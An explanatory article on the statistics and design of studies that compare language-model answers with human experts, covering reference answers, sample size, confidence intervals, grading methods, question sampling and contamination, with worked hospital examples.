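# Comparing model answers with expert answers: reference answers, sample size and small question sets

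## What an expert-versus-model comparison is

An expert-versus-model comparison is a study that compares an AI model's answers to a set of questions with the work of human experts. The model is usually a language model, a program that generates text in response to a written prompt. Researchers have run such studies on cancer treatment, theoretical physics and everyday professional work, often to find out whether a model does as well as an expert. The result depends heavily on how the researchers obtained the questions, experts and grades.

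Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a language model can answer questions about kidney disease as well as its own specialists can. A researcher collects 40 questions and obtains a reference answer for each, which is the answer treated as correct. The model answers each question once, and three kidney specialists answer the same questions without seeing the model's answers or each other's. A grader (a person, a matching rule or another language model) then checks every answer against the reference answer. The model gets 30 right, or 75%, and the specialists get 28, 32 and 35. If the researcher had recruited only the specialist who scored 28, the hospital would have concluded that the model beats its doctors.

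In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025) put 50 questions that had come up in radiation oncology clinics to three senior specialists and one medical language model. Physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which came from the model. The specialists averaged 3.63 and the model 3.38, a difference that was not statistically significant, but one of the three specialists did score significantly higher than the model.

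### Three roles for an expert

An expert in such a study can write the reference answers, compete against the model, or judge the answers.

For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research problems with worked solutions, but no physicist sat the test. The organisers doubt that any single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it. GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, got the final answer right on 49 problems. This 98% measures the model's agreement with answers that experts had worked out at leisure, and there is no score from another physicist to compare it with.

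Experts who compete with the model answer the same questions, and their scores form the expert baseline. The three kidney specialists and the three radiation oncologists are examples.

Experts who judge answers don't have to write any themselves. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists compared answers from rival AI tools without knowing which tool had produced each one. Hiding this from graders is called blinding.

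A study can use experts both to produce work and to judge it, with different people in each role. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write work tasks and complete them. Other professionals from the same occupations then ranked the unlabeled human and AI work.

### One expert in two roles

Experts are scarce and expensive, so a study may have the same person write the reference answers and take the test. Suppose the kidney specialist who scored 32 out of 40 had also written the reference answers. The specialist's score would rise to 40, because the eight wrong answers would now count as correct. If the model's errors are unrelated to the specialist's, about six of its 30 right answers fall on those eight questions, and the grader would mark all six wrong. The model's score would drop to about 24 out of 40,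 or 60%, unless it repeated some of the specialist's mistakes. A true gap of five percentage points, 80% against 75%, would be measured as a gap of about 40.

The same problem can occur in medical studies that check one diagnostic test against a trusted standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes "incorporation bias", in which the test under study forms part of the standard and so looks more accurate than it is. The article also describes "diagnostic review bias", in which someone who knows that the new test came out positive may search the trusted test's results harder for signs of disease. Similarly, a specialist who reads the model's answer before settling the reference answer could raise or lower the model's score, depending on what that specialist thinks of AI.

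A different problem arises when experts grade other people's answers against a reference answer they wrote themselves. Many specialist questions have several acceptable answers, and the expert has already committed to one. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that language-model judges given a reference answer favour responses that resemble it in structure and key words, and often penalise valid solutions that differ from it. Human experts probably do this too, though perhaps to a different degree. Dennstädt's study had a milder version of the problem, since the physician who had asked each question also graded the answers to it. A second, randomly chosen physician also graded every answer, and the results were similar.

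Language models can favour their own answers when they judge a comparison they are part of. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden. Because a model's own answer might really be the best, the study compared the rank the model gave it with the average rank the other seven models gave the same answer. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. Revealing the names reduced the bias by only 0.09 of a place, so the models were presumably responding to something in the answers themselves, such as style.

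That experiment uses the opinions of other models as its standard, while *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools* uses the rankings of human specialists. In that paper, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the specialists', averaging −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

People are less predictable when they grade themselves. In *Validation of rubric‐based evaluation for bachelor's theses*, students gave their own theses an average mark of 9.08, while the teachers' committee gave 7.87. But in *Self-assessment differences between genders in a low-stakes objective structured clinical examination (OSCE)*, 33 medical students rated their own performance lower than the older students who examined them did. A researcher therefore cannot let competitors grade themselves and then subtract a standard correction.

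Blinding offers limited protection against bias, because graders may still recognise where an answer came from. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians with ChatGPT on advice about medicines, the three graders had also written the paper, and they could reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT even without labels. The paper lists both facts as possible sources of bias. Assigning different people to each role is better protection, although graders may still guess the source of an answer.

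### What 40 questions stand for

The doctors at the hospital will have different questions next month, and the study is useful only if the model's score on these 40 helps predict how well it will answer those. Statisticians treat the question set as a sample from a population, here all the questions of the same kind that the researcher might have collected. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this idea to language models by treating the questions as random draws from an infinite "super-population". The model's true accuracy across that population can't be observed. Its score on the sample is an estimate of that accuracy, and another 40 equally good questions would have given a somewhat different estimate.

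In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

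Sometimes only the answers to a fixed set of questions matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions a driving-knowledge test whose questions are public, and an important open problem, where the aim is to solve that particular problem. A hospital choosing a tool for its doctors also needs to know how well the tool answers questions outside the set.

The random draw is an idealisation. *TheoPhysEval* invited experts its organisers knew, and it acknowledges that this partly shaped the mix of topics. Its questions are closer to a sample of the problems those contacts would write than to a sample of theoretical physics at large.

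### The standard error and the confidence interval

How far might the model's 75% lie from its true accuracy? The standard error measures the typical distance between a sample score and the population value. When each answer is simply right or wrong, and the questions are independent of one another, Miller gives the formula as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed score and n is the number of questions. For the hospital's study, p(1 − p) is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Dividing by 40 gives 0.0047, and the square root of that is 0.068. The standard error is about 7 percentage points.

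A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. Here that is about 13 points, so the interval runs from roughly 62% to 88%. The "95%" means that if the researcher drew many sets of 40 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. The formula is only approximate with so few questions, and other ways of calculating the interval work better for small sets.

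All three specialists' scores (70%, 80% and 87.5%) fall inside the model's interval, which shows how little can be learned from 40 questions about a gap of five points. This is not a proper test of the difference, though. Everyone answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would make better use of them. Wang makes the same point about small question sets with two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. The choice of questions alone gives the number of right answers a standard deviation of five, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that one model is better.

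The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. With 160 questions, it would fall to 3.4 points. An interval of plus or minus three points would take about 800 questions.

### Random error and bias

The standard error measures random error, which would make the result too high in some repeats of the study with new questions and too low in others. The formula above does not account for bias, which is error in the same direction every time.

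In the version of the study where one specialist wrote the reference answers, a model with a true accuracy of 75% scored 60%. With 40 questions, the interval around that score runs from about 45% to 75%, which just includes the true accuracy. With 4,000 questions and the same specialist, the model would still score about 60%, but the interval would shrink to between 58.5% and 61.5%. The larger study would be more misleading because its narrower interval would exclude the true accuracy.

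In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found a similar effect in simulations of studies that use language models as judges. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because the intervals shrank while the error from the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt did not.

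Some of that error is random because it depends on which judge the researcher picked from many plausible ones. Averaging over several judges, unlike adding questions, reduces this error, but it cannot remove a preference that all the judges share. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. If some of that advantage is undeserved, a larger panel of similar judges would reproduce it. Messing therefore separates reliability, or how far results vary between judges, prompts and questions, from validity, which includes whether the judges are right. Checking the judges requires outside evidence, such as answers already known to be correct.

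### Where the errors come from

The hospital's study has five sources of error to deal with.

| Source of error | How it enters the study | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Another 40 questions might be easier or harder | More questions, and a sounder way of drawing them |
| Reference answers | Some are wrong, or the question has more than one right answer | Checks by independent experts |
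| Variation between runs of the model | The model may answer the same question differently next time | Several runs of each question |
| Graders | Another grader would mark some answers differently | Several independent, blinded graders |
| Choice of experts | Three other specialists might score higher or lower | More experts, and a stated rule for recruiting them |

The largest source of variation depends on the design. When answers are graded against a fixed key, it tends to be the questions. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, differences between questions within the same category made up about 72% of the variance of the average score. On a safety test with three language models as judges, the choice of judge was the largest component, at 43.8% of the variance.

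*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected each model's answers three times and had the same panel of three language-model judges grade each collection three times. Re-running the model moved the scores 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as re-running the panel, though re-running a judge is different from replacing it. On that evidence, a researcher with a fixed panel should spend spare money on more runs of the model. Chandra and colleagues ran their full set of problems only once per model, and they ask readers to keep the resulting uncertainty in mind.

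Human experts make errors too. Professionals grading the same work in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *TheoPhysEval*, several of GPT-6-Astra's answers looked wrong at first but turned out to be right when the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. In a set of 50 problems, each such correction raises the model's score by two percentage points.

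## Stating the claim and choosing a form of comparison

When the hospital asks whether the model is "as good as" its kidney specialists, it may want to know whether the model gives the answers specialists would give, is more accurate than they are, or is at worst slightly less accurate. The researcher has to choose one of these claims before collecting any questions, because some forms of comparison cannot support some claims, however many questions the study has.

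### Three claims

To claim agreement is to claim that the model's answers match the experts' answers, whoever is right. Experts don't always agree with one another, so the model's rate of agreement with them needs to be compared with their rate of agreement with each other. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a language model to compare pieces of professional work as human graders would. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, not far below the 71% rate at which they agreed with each other.

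Superiority is the claim that the model is more accurate than the experts, or d > 0, where d is the model's accuracy minus the experts' accuracy across the whole population of questions. A study supports this claim when the entire confidence interval for d lies above zero.

Non-inferiority is the claim that the model is not worse than the experts by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is m, the claim is that d > −m, and the entire confidence interval has to lie above −m. Medical researchers use this design when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the old one, so that a slightly lower cure rate would be an acceptable price. The hospital is in a similar position, since a model that answers at three in the morning might be worth having even if it makes a few more mistakes. (A claim of equivalence is stricter, and requires d to lie between −m and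 +m.)

The margin should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A margin of ten percentage points would let the model get one more question in ten wrong than the specialists do, which might be tolerable for questions about diet but not about drug doses. The hospital also has to fix the margin before anyone sees the results, because someone who knows that the model trailed by six points can easily find reasons for a margin of eight.

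Before seeing the scores, the researcher also has to say whether the claim is about the average specialist, the best one or some other standard. A researcher who chooses afterwards can pick the comparison that makes the model look best.

### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

Suppose we compare the model with the specialist who got 32 of the 40 questions right. Both got 25 questions right, the model alone got another 5, the specialist alone got another 7, and both got the last 3 wrong. The model's score is two questions, or 5 percentage points, lower. The usual formula for paired answers gives a 95% confidence interval for d of about −22 to +12 percentage points.

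This interval contains zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also contains a shortfall of 20 points, which would mean one extra wrong answer in every five questions. With a margin of ten points, 40 questions were too few to tell whether the model is inferior or non-inferior. Likewise, the non-significant difference in the radiation oncology study by Dennstädt and colleagues doesn't show that the model was as good as the specialists.

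A small enough study will miss almost any difference. Suppose an expert gets nine of ten questions right and the model gets four, all of them among the expert's nine. They differ on five questions, and the expert is right on all five. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that lopsided would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. This is above the conventional 5% threshold, so a gap of 50 percentage points would count as "no significant difference". Such a result doesn't establish that the model is as accurate as the expert, because asking fewer questions makes it easier to obtain.

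With 4,000 questions and the same proportions as in the 40-question example, the interval for d would run from about −6.7 to −3.3 points. The model would then be significantly worse than the specialist but also non-inferior by a ten-point margin, and the hospital would need to know both. Showing non-inferiority with a narrow margin usually takes far more than a few dozen questions.

### Matching a reference answer

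In the simplest form of comparison, each question has one reference answer. The researcher decides in advance what counts as a match, such as the same letter in a multiple-choice test, a number within 1% of the reference, or the same diagnosis under another name. The score is the share of the model's answers that match. This method is cheap and repeatable and needs no expert for grading.

The score measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference answers, so it measures accuracy only to the extent that those answers are right. Suppose the specialist who wrote the hospital's 40 reference answers got two of them wrong. A model that gets all 40 questions right will match 38 references and score 95%. A worse model that gives the same answers as the specialist, including the two mistakes, will score 100%. The specialist's own answers would also score 100%, so the score can never show that a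 model is better than the specialist.

The researcher can send the mismatches back to experts and ask which answer is right, as *TheoPhysEval* did. This can show that the model's answer was better, but the evidence then comes from experts comparing the two answers on their merits, not from the matching score, which only identified the answers to review.

Matching can show that a model is more accurate than specialists who had no part in writing the reference answers. The model and the specialists answer the same questions, and the grader marks them all against the same key. This works only if the key is more reliable than the specialists being graded. A panel with time and textbooks might produce such a key for questions that a single doctor answers in two minutes. For some questions, later evidence establishes the answer, for example when a biopsy settles a diagnosis. The reference is then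 no longer one expert's opinion, and a model could outscore any of the specialists.

### Scoring against a rubric

Many professional questions have no single right answer. A lawyer advising a client or a doctor explaining the options for dialysis can organise the answer in several good ways. For such questions, experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A grader checks each answer against every criterion and adds up the points. In BigLaw Bench, a set of 100 legal tasks from the company Harvey, answers earn points for structure, style and substance and lose them for invented facts or irrelevant material.

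A rubric can support claims of superiority or non-inferiority if the researcher also scores experts' answers with it. The model could outscore the person who wrote the rubric, who may forget a point when answering under time pressure. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of, so an answer gets no credit for raising an important issue that the author didn't expect.

A rubric score compares a model with experts only if the grading uses experts' answers. In *BRIDGE* (2026), the language model Gemini 3 Pro graded other models' work on *GDPval* tasks from 1 to 5, where 5 was meant to approximate expert performance and 4 counted as success. Gemini wasn't given the professionals' own work, and the paper calls the scores "at best a proxy" for what experts would prefer.

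Rubrics may also miss differences that an experienced reader would notice. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench. They instructed the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) in respects such as precision, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, choosing the better one each time. The researchers then checked whether each method recovered the intended order.

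The lawyers preferred the higher-level answer in 66.9% of pairs. Rubric scores favored it in 54.2%, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. The gap grew when Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task. The average correlation with the intended order was then 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Pooling helps because individual errors tend to cancel out. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 votes, and if voters are right 67% of the time and vote independently, a majority of 17 will be right more than nine times in ten.

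Choosing was also faster than scoring, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment compared with 4.7. The rubrics did poorly partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

A weakness of the preference result is that the higher-level answers tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues produced new versions of the lower-level answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and brought lawyers back to judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the preference method's advantage over chance. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions. But if the lawyers were simply impressed by length, preference is a much less sensitive measure than the headline figures suggest.

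Yang and colleagues didn't have the lawyers grade work by other lawyers, so the experiment compares grading methods rather than models with lawyers. Its results support using preferences in studies that need to detect a difference in overall quality. A rubric is still better for finding out what an answer got wrong, because a preference doesn't list the missed points.

### Blinded preference

In a blinded preference study, an expert and a model do the same task, and another expert compares the two unlabeled pieces of work and says which is better, or that they are equally good. This method doesn't require a reference answer, and it allows the model to be rated above the expert, which is impossible when the model is scored on how well it matches an expert's answer.

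*GDPval* is the best-known example. Its public portion has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, and each task took professionals about seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts at every task from each model, and three professionals compared each attempt with the human's work. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as just over half of the tasks, then corrected it to just under half in the 2026 version of the paper.

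Later models have done far better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These percentages combine wins with ties, so a model can appear to match the human even when graders preferred the human's work much more often. For example, a model that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 50% has a combined rate of 50%. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes *GDPval* results, treats the win rate and the combined rate as separate measures and shows the win rate by default. The distinction hardly matters for GPT-5.5, because the human's work won only 15.1% of the time. The model therefore won more often than it lost, unless about 70% or more of all comparisons were ties.

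A later version of the test, GDPval-AA, run by the company Artificial Analysis, rates models against each other, so its ratings don't show how any model compares with a professional. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives these ratings in its results table instead of a wins-or-ties figure. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rating of about 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 about 1,760. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares pieces of work in pairs, and the scale in version 2.1 is set so that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has a rating of 1,600.

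Even a large majority of wins doesn't show that the model's work is correct. The *GDPval* graders chose the work that better fulfilled the request, often considering style, format and appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and stood out for document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude's win rate was 48% on PowerPoint files and 14% on plain text. The plain-text tasks came from different occupations from the PowerPoint tasks, so layout may explain only part of that gap.

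Graders can also miss mistakes. They spent 109 minutes on average on their first review of a task, while the professionals had needed 404 minutes to do the work. Graders could easily miss an error that shows up only when someone redoes the calculation. If both pieces of work contain the same error, it has no effect on the result.

A win rate also counts every loss equally. When other professionals reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about half of its attempts acceptable but weaker than the human's, and about 29% bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. In the remaining 23% of ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5 had done better.

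Two models with the same win rate could therefore carry very different risks. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the savings from using models leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also leaves out this cost. It credits an AI system with a task's dollar value whenever a model judge scores its work as a win or a tie. A dangerous failure earns nothing, the same as a memo that loses because it is slightly clumsy, although the failure could cost an employer far more than the task was worth.

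### Identification

In an identification study, judges see an expert's answer alongside one or more answers from a model and try to pick out the expert's. The result is the share of correct picks, which the reader has to compare with the share that guessing would produce. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with one model answer per question and 20% of the time with four.

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) ran such a study on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further on Dennett's writings. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without selecting the best. For each question, twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to identify his answer among the five.

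The researchers had predicted that the experts would succeed on about eight questions out of ten. The experts averaged 5.08, where guessing would have given two. On a simple model in which an expert recognises Dennett on k questions and guesses on the rest, the expected score is k + (10 − k)/5, so an average of 5.08 implies that the experts recognised Dennett on about 3.9 of the ten questions. On two questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

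GPT-3 is many generations old, so the result doesn't show what current models can do, but the method still has the same limits. The judges were looking for the answer that sounded most like Dennett, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that the model could produce text in Dennett's style that he would not endorse. A kidney specialist's style is probably easier to imitate than Dennett's, and an imitation with a tenfold error in the dose might pass as the specialist's answer, especially if the judges are attending to tone.

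Judges may correctly identify which answer came from the model even if the expert's answer was no better. In *GDPval*, some models were recognisable by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. If a handful of judges do no better than chance on ten questions, that doesn't establish that the two sources are indistinguishable, because such a small sample could miss a real difference.

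### Matching the claim to the form

The hospital wants to know whether it can rely on the model's answers, so its claim is about accuracy. It should use matching, with specialists who did not write the reference answers, and fix the margin in advance. If it wanted to know whose explanations its doctors would rather read, blinded preference would be the right form.

| Claim | Suitable form | What the study also needs |
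|---|---|---|
| The model gives the answers that experts give | Matching | The rate at which experts agree with each other |
| The model is more accurate than the experts who wrote the reference answers | None of the four alone | Later outcomes, or independent experts who decide who was right wherever the answers differ |
| The model is more accurate than other experts | Matching | Those experts' scores on the same questions, a key more reliable than they are, and an interval for d entirely above zero |
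| The model is no less accurate than other experts by more than m | Matching | The same scores and key, a margin fixed in advance, and an interval for d entirely above −m |
| The model covers the points that experts consider important | Rubric | Experts' answers scored on the same rubric, if the claim compares the two |
| Experts prefer the model's work to another expert's | Blinded preference | Separate figures for wins, ties and losses, and a check for serious errors |
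| Judges can tell the model's answers from an expert's | Identification | The score that guessing would produce |

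## Selecting the questions

The 40 questions in the hospital's study should resemble the ones its doctors will ask next month. If the researcher asks three colleagues for good questions, the colleagues will probably remember their strangest patients. The model might then do badly on rare diseases that doctors would seldom ask it about. The researcher should instead define the population of questions first, then draw from it by a fixed rule.

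### Drawing the sample

The population might be every question about kidney disease that a doctor at the hospital asks a specialist. The definition should settle borderline cases, such as questions about children or questions that come with a scan. The researcher then needs a sampling frame, the list to draw questions from. Here it could be a log of the 1,200 written questions that the specialists received last year. The log leaves out questions that doctors asked by phone, which may be more urgent, so the study provides little evidence about those.

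The simplest method is to have a computer pick 40 of the 1,200 questions at random, but chance can still produce an unrepresentative mixture. If 10% of the questions concern transplants, a random 40 will contain four of them on average, but about one time in twelve it will contain one or none. The researcher can prevent this by dividing the log into groups, called strata, and drawing a fixed number at random from each, in this case four transplant questions and 36 others.

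Four questions are too few to give a good estimate of the model's accuracy on transplants. If the hospital particularly cares about that accuracy, the researcher can draw 20 questions from each group and weight the results by each group's share of the log. Suppose the model gets 60% of the transplant questions right and 80% of the others. The plain average is 70%, but the estimate for the hospital's actual mix of questions is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%.

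In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) used a random sample to study how language models handle open mathematical conjectures, because famous successes give an incomplete picture. They started with 3,030 conjectures from recent papers that a language model had labelled as open. They removed 769 whose papers did not have mathematics as their main subject, and a second model rejected another 337 as not open. This left 1,924 conjectures. They then chose 200 of the source papers at random and took one random conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

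They decided against taking a fixed number of conjectures from each field of mathematics, because that would have given too much weight to fields that publish few. Taking one conjecture per paper also affects the weights, since a conjecture in a paper with ten is one-tenth as likely to be chosen as the only conjecture in a paper.

Few benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, select their questions by random sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions, while 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever questions are easiest to get.

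Any peculiarity of a convenience sample affects the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME doesn't show how well it would do on problems with harder arithmetic. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they selected their problems and, if they used a convenience sample, to discuss how far their conclusions generalise.

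### Exclusions

Some questions in the log will be unusable, for example duplicates or questions that lack an essential test result. Before the model answers any questions, the researcher should write the rules for excluding unusable ones. The researcher should also record how many questions each rule removes.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) records how its questions were selected. It began with 228 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), a set of 2,500 hard questions in over a hundred subjects. Removing questions with images left 178, and removing multiple-choice questions left 144. A manual review cut these to 99 by dropping questions that didn't need several steps of physical reasoning, such as those that tested only recall. Nine of the 99 went to a separate check of how well raters agreed. Another 11 were dropped during labelling, some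 because they were ill-posed, which left 79. These steps limit the results to text-only reasoning problems with short answers, rather than all the physics in the original set.

Excluding questions after the model has answered can bias the score. Suppose the model gets 30 of 40 questions right, and the researcher rereads the ten it got wrong, finds two of them ambiguous and drops them. The score rises from 75% to 79%. Some of the 30 questions the model got right may be just as ambiguous, but the researcher hasn't reread those.

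Physicists audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only the questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt, and removed the flawed ones. This saved a lot of expert time, but any flawed question stayed in if the model had been marked correct on at least one attempt. Reviewing a random sample of the questions the model got right would show how much this matters.

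### Four sources of questions

Researchers without a log of real questions have to get them elsewhere, and each source has drawbacks.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Chance that the model saw the answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user queries | High, including missing details and odd wording | Cheap to collect, but experts must write the reference answers | Low for a private log, higher for a public forum |
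| Examinations | Limited, because the question supplies what is needed and often lists the options | Low, since an official answer key usually exists | High if the questions and answers are public |
| Questions written by experts for the study | Depends on the writer, who may produce unusually tidy cases | High | Low until someone publishes them |
| Questions adapted from unpublished work | High for research, low for routine work | High, and few people can supply them | Low, though published work may contain a similar solution |

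Medical studies often use invented cases. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies. Twenty-one used invented or curated cases, and ten used real clinical data. The reviewers judged 24 of the 31 to be at high risk of bias in patient selection, mainly because those studies didn't use consecutive real patients.

Invented cases can make a task easier by including everything the model needs. One of the reviewed studies asked a model to detect bloodstream infections caused by catheters. Its specificity (the share of uninfected patients it correctly identified as uninfected) was 35% when it saw only parts of the patients' charts, and rose to 75% when the researchers supplied the missing parts.

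The style of a question may also affect accuracy. In another of the reviewed studies, accuracy was 92% on informal questions like those on social media and 69% on formal questions about guidelines. The formal questions may have been harder, but either way, questions from a patient forum would be a poor guide to how well the model answers doctors.

In *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*, Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies, which each used between 7 and 1,461 questions. Researchers wrote the questions themselves in 21 of the studies and used official examination material in 13. Dashti and colleagues judged 22 studies to be at high risk of bias in question selection, mostly because their questions didn't come from official or validated sources. Researchers who write their own questions can choose topics and wording that suit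 the model, even without meaning to. Examination questions reduce this risk, but Dashti and colleagues acknowledge that some questions and answers may have been public, and so may have been in the models' training data.

New questions from experts are expensive. Phan and colleagues offered $500,000 in prizes, an average of $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the final set, not counting the cost of review. For *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 42 former science olympiad medallists and team coaches, along with 45 scientists. These recruits wrote more than 700 questions, and experts selected 160 for release in a final review.

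Questions from unpublished work can be both realistic and new, as in *TheoPhysEval*. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Contributors had to supply a proof of at most eight pages. They agreed not to work for AI companies during the project, and not to discuss their problems with any AI system except through a service that kept no record of them. After trials through that service, the organisers discarded two other problems because the answers followed quickly from published results.

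### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. The score then partly measures memory, so it overstates how well the model would do on new questions.

The surest way to keep models from being trained on the questions is to write new ones and keep them private. Researchers who want to publish their questions can hold some back, as Wang and colleagues did with *FrontierScience*. If a later model does much better on the published questions than on equally hard private ones, it may have been trained on the published ones. Researchers can also put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in the published file so that developers can find and remove it from their training data.

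A model that can search the web may find an answer it never saw in training. Phan and colleagues looked for questions that models answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find.

A new question may still resemble an old one. One of the ten problems in *First Proof Second Batch* was analogous to a problem its author had already solved in print. Three of the four AI systems that were tested solved it, all by adapting the published proof. Their success is weaker evidence that they can solve problems unlike any in the literature, although they didn't memorise the answer and a mathematician might also have adapted the proof.

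### Published against new questions

Researchers can check for contamination by giving a model both published and new questions and comparing the scores. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) used 50 multiple-choice questions from a revision book by Solomon and 50 new ones. Five models answered all 100 questions in English and Turkish, giving 1,000 answers.

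The models got 98.4% of the published questions right and 97.0% of the new ones, a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −4.1 to +1.3. An equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval because it tests each side of the margin separately. The whole interval fell within the five-point margin the researchers had fixed in advance, so they concluded that the models were equally accurate on the two halves.

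This is weak evidence against contamination, because the questions were easy for the models. A model that had memorised every published answer could score at most 100% on the published half, which is only three points above the 97.0% for the new half and within the margin. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores and wide margin limit what the comparison can show. They also point out that the new questions test the same standard knowledge as the old ones, so facts memorised from textbooks would help with both.

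A large gap wouldn't have proved contamination either, since the published questions might have been easier. To check, the researcher could give both halves to geneticists who haven't read the book. Suppose a model scores 90% on the published half and 70% on the new half, while the geneticists score 85% and 75%. Differences in difficulty could explain about ten points of the model's 20-point gap. The other ten would suggest contamination, but they could also be due to chance. For a model that gets about 80% of questions right, the 95% interval for the difference between two sets of 50 questions is roughly plus or minus 16 points.

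### Selecting by difficulty

Easy questions also make it hard to compare models with one another. In the genetics study, every model answered the same 88 of the 100 questions correctly in both languages, so the models' scores could differ only on the other 12.

Many researchers therefore try candidate questions on existing models and keep those that the models fail. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts and sent on about 13,000 questions that the models had failed. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean examination questions, started with 68,214 questions and dropped every one that any of four models answered correctly, which left 3,466. This filtering leaves room for scores to rise, so the questions can measure improvement for longer as models get better.

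Filtering also concentrates wrong reference answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 5%, or 50, have wrong reference answers. A model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions and never matches a wrong reference. If the researcher keeps only the questions it fails, the set contains 190 sound questions and all 50 flawed ones. The share with wrong references is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19) ≈ 21%

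The filter has quadrupled the share of questions with wrong references. A future model that solved every sound question would score only 79% on this set, so part of the apparent room for improvement does not exist. The problem gets worse with better filtering models. If the filtering model solved 95% of the sound questions, about 51% of the surviving questions would have wrong references. The real shares would be somewhat lower, because models sometimes make the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference, and the filter removes those questions.

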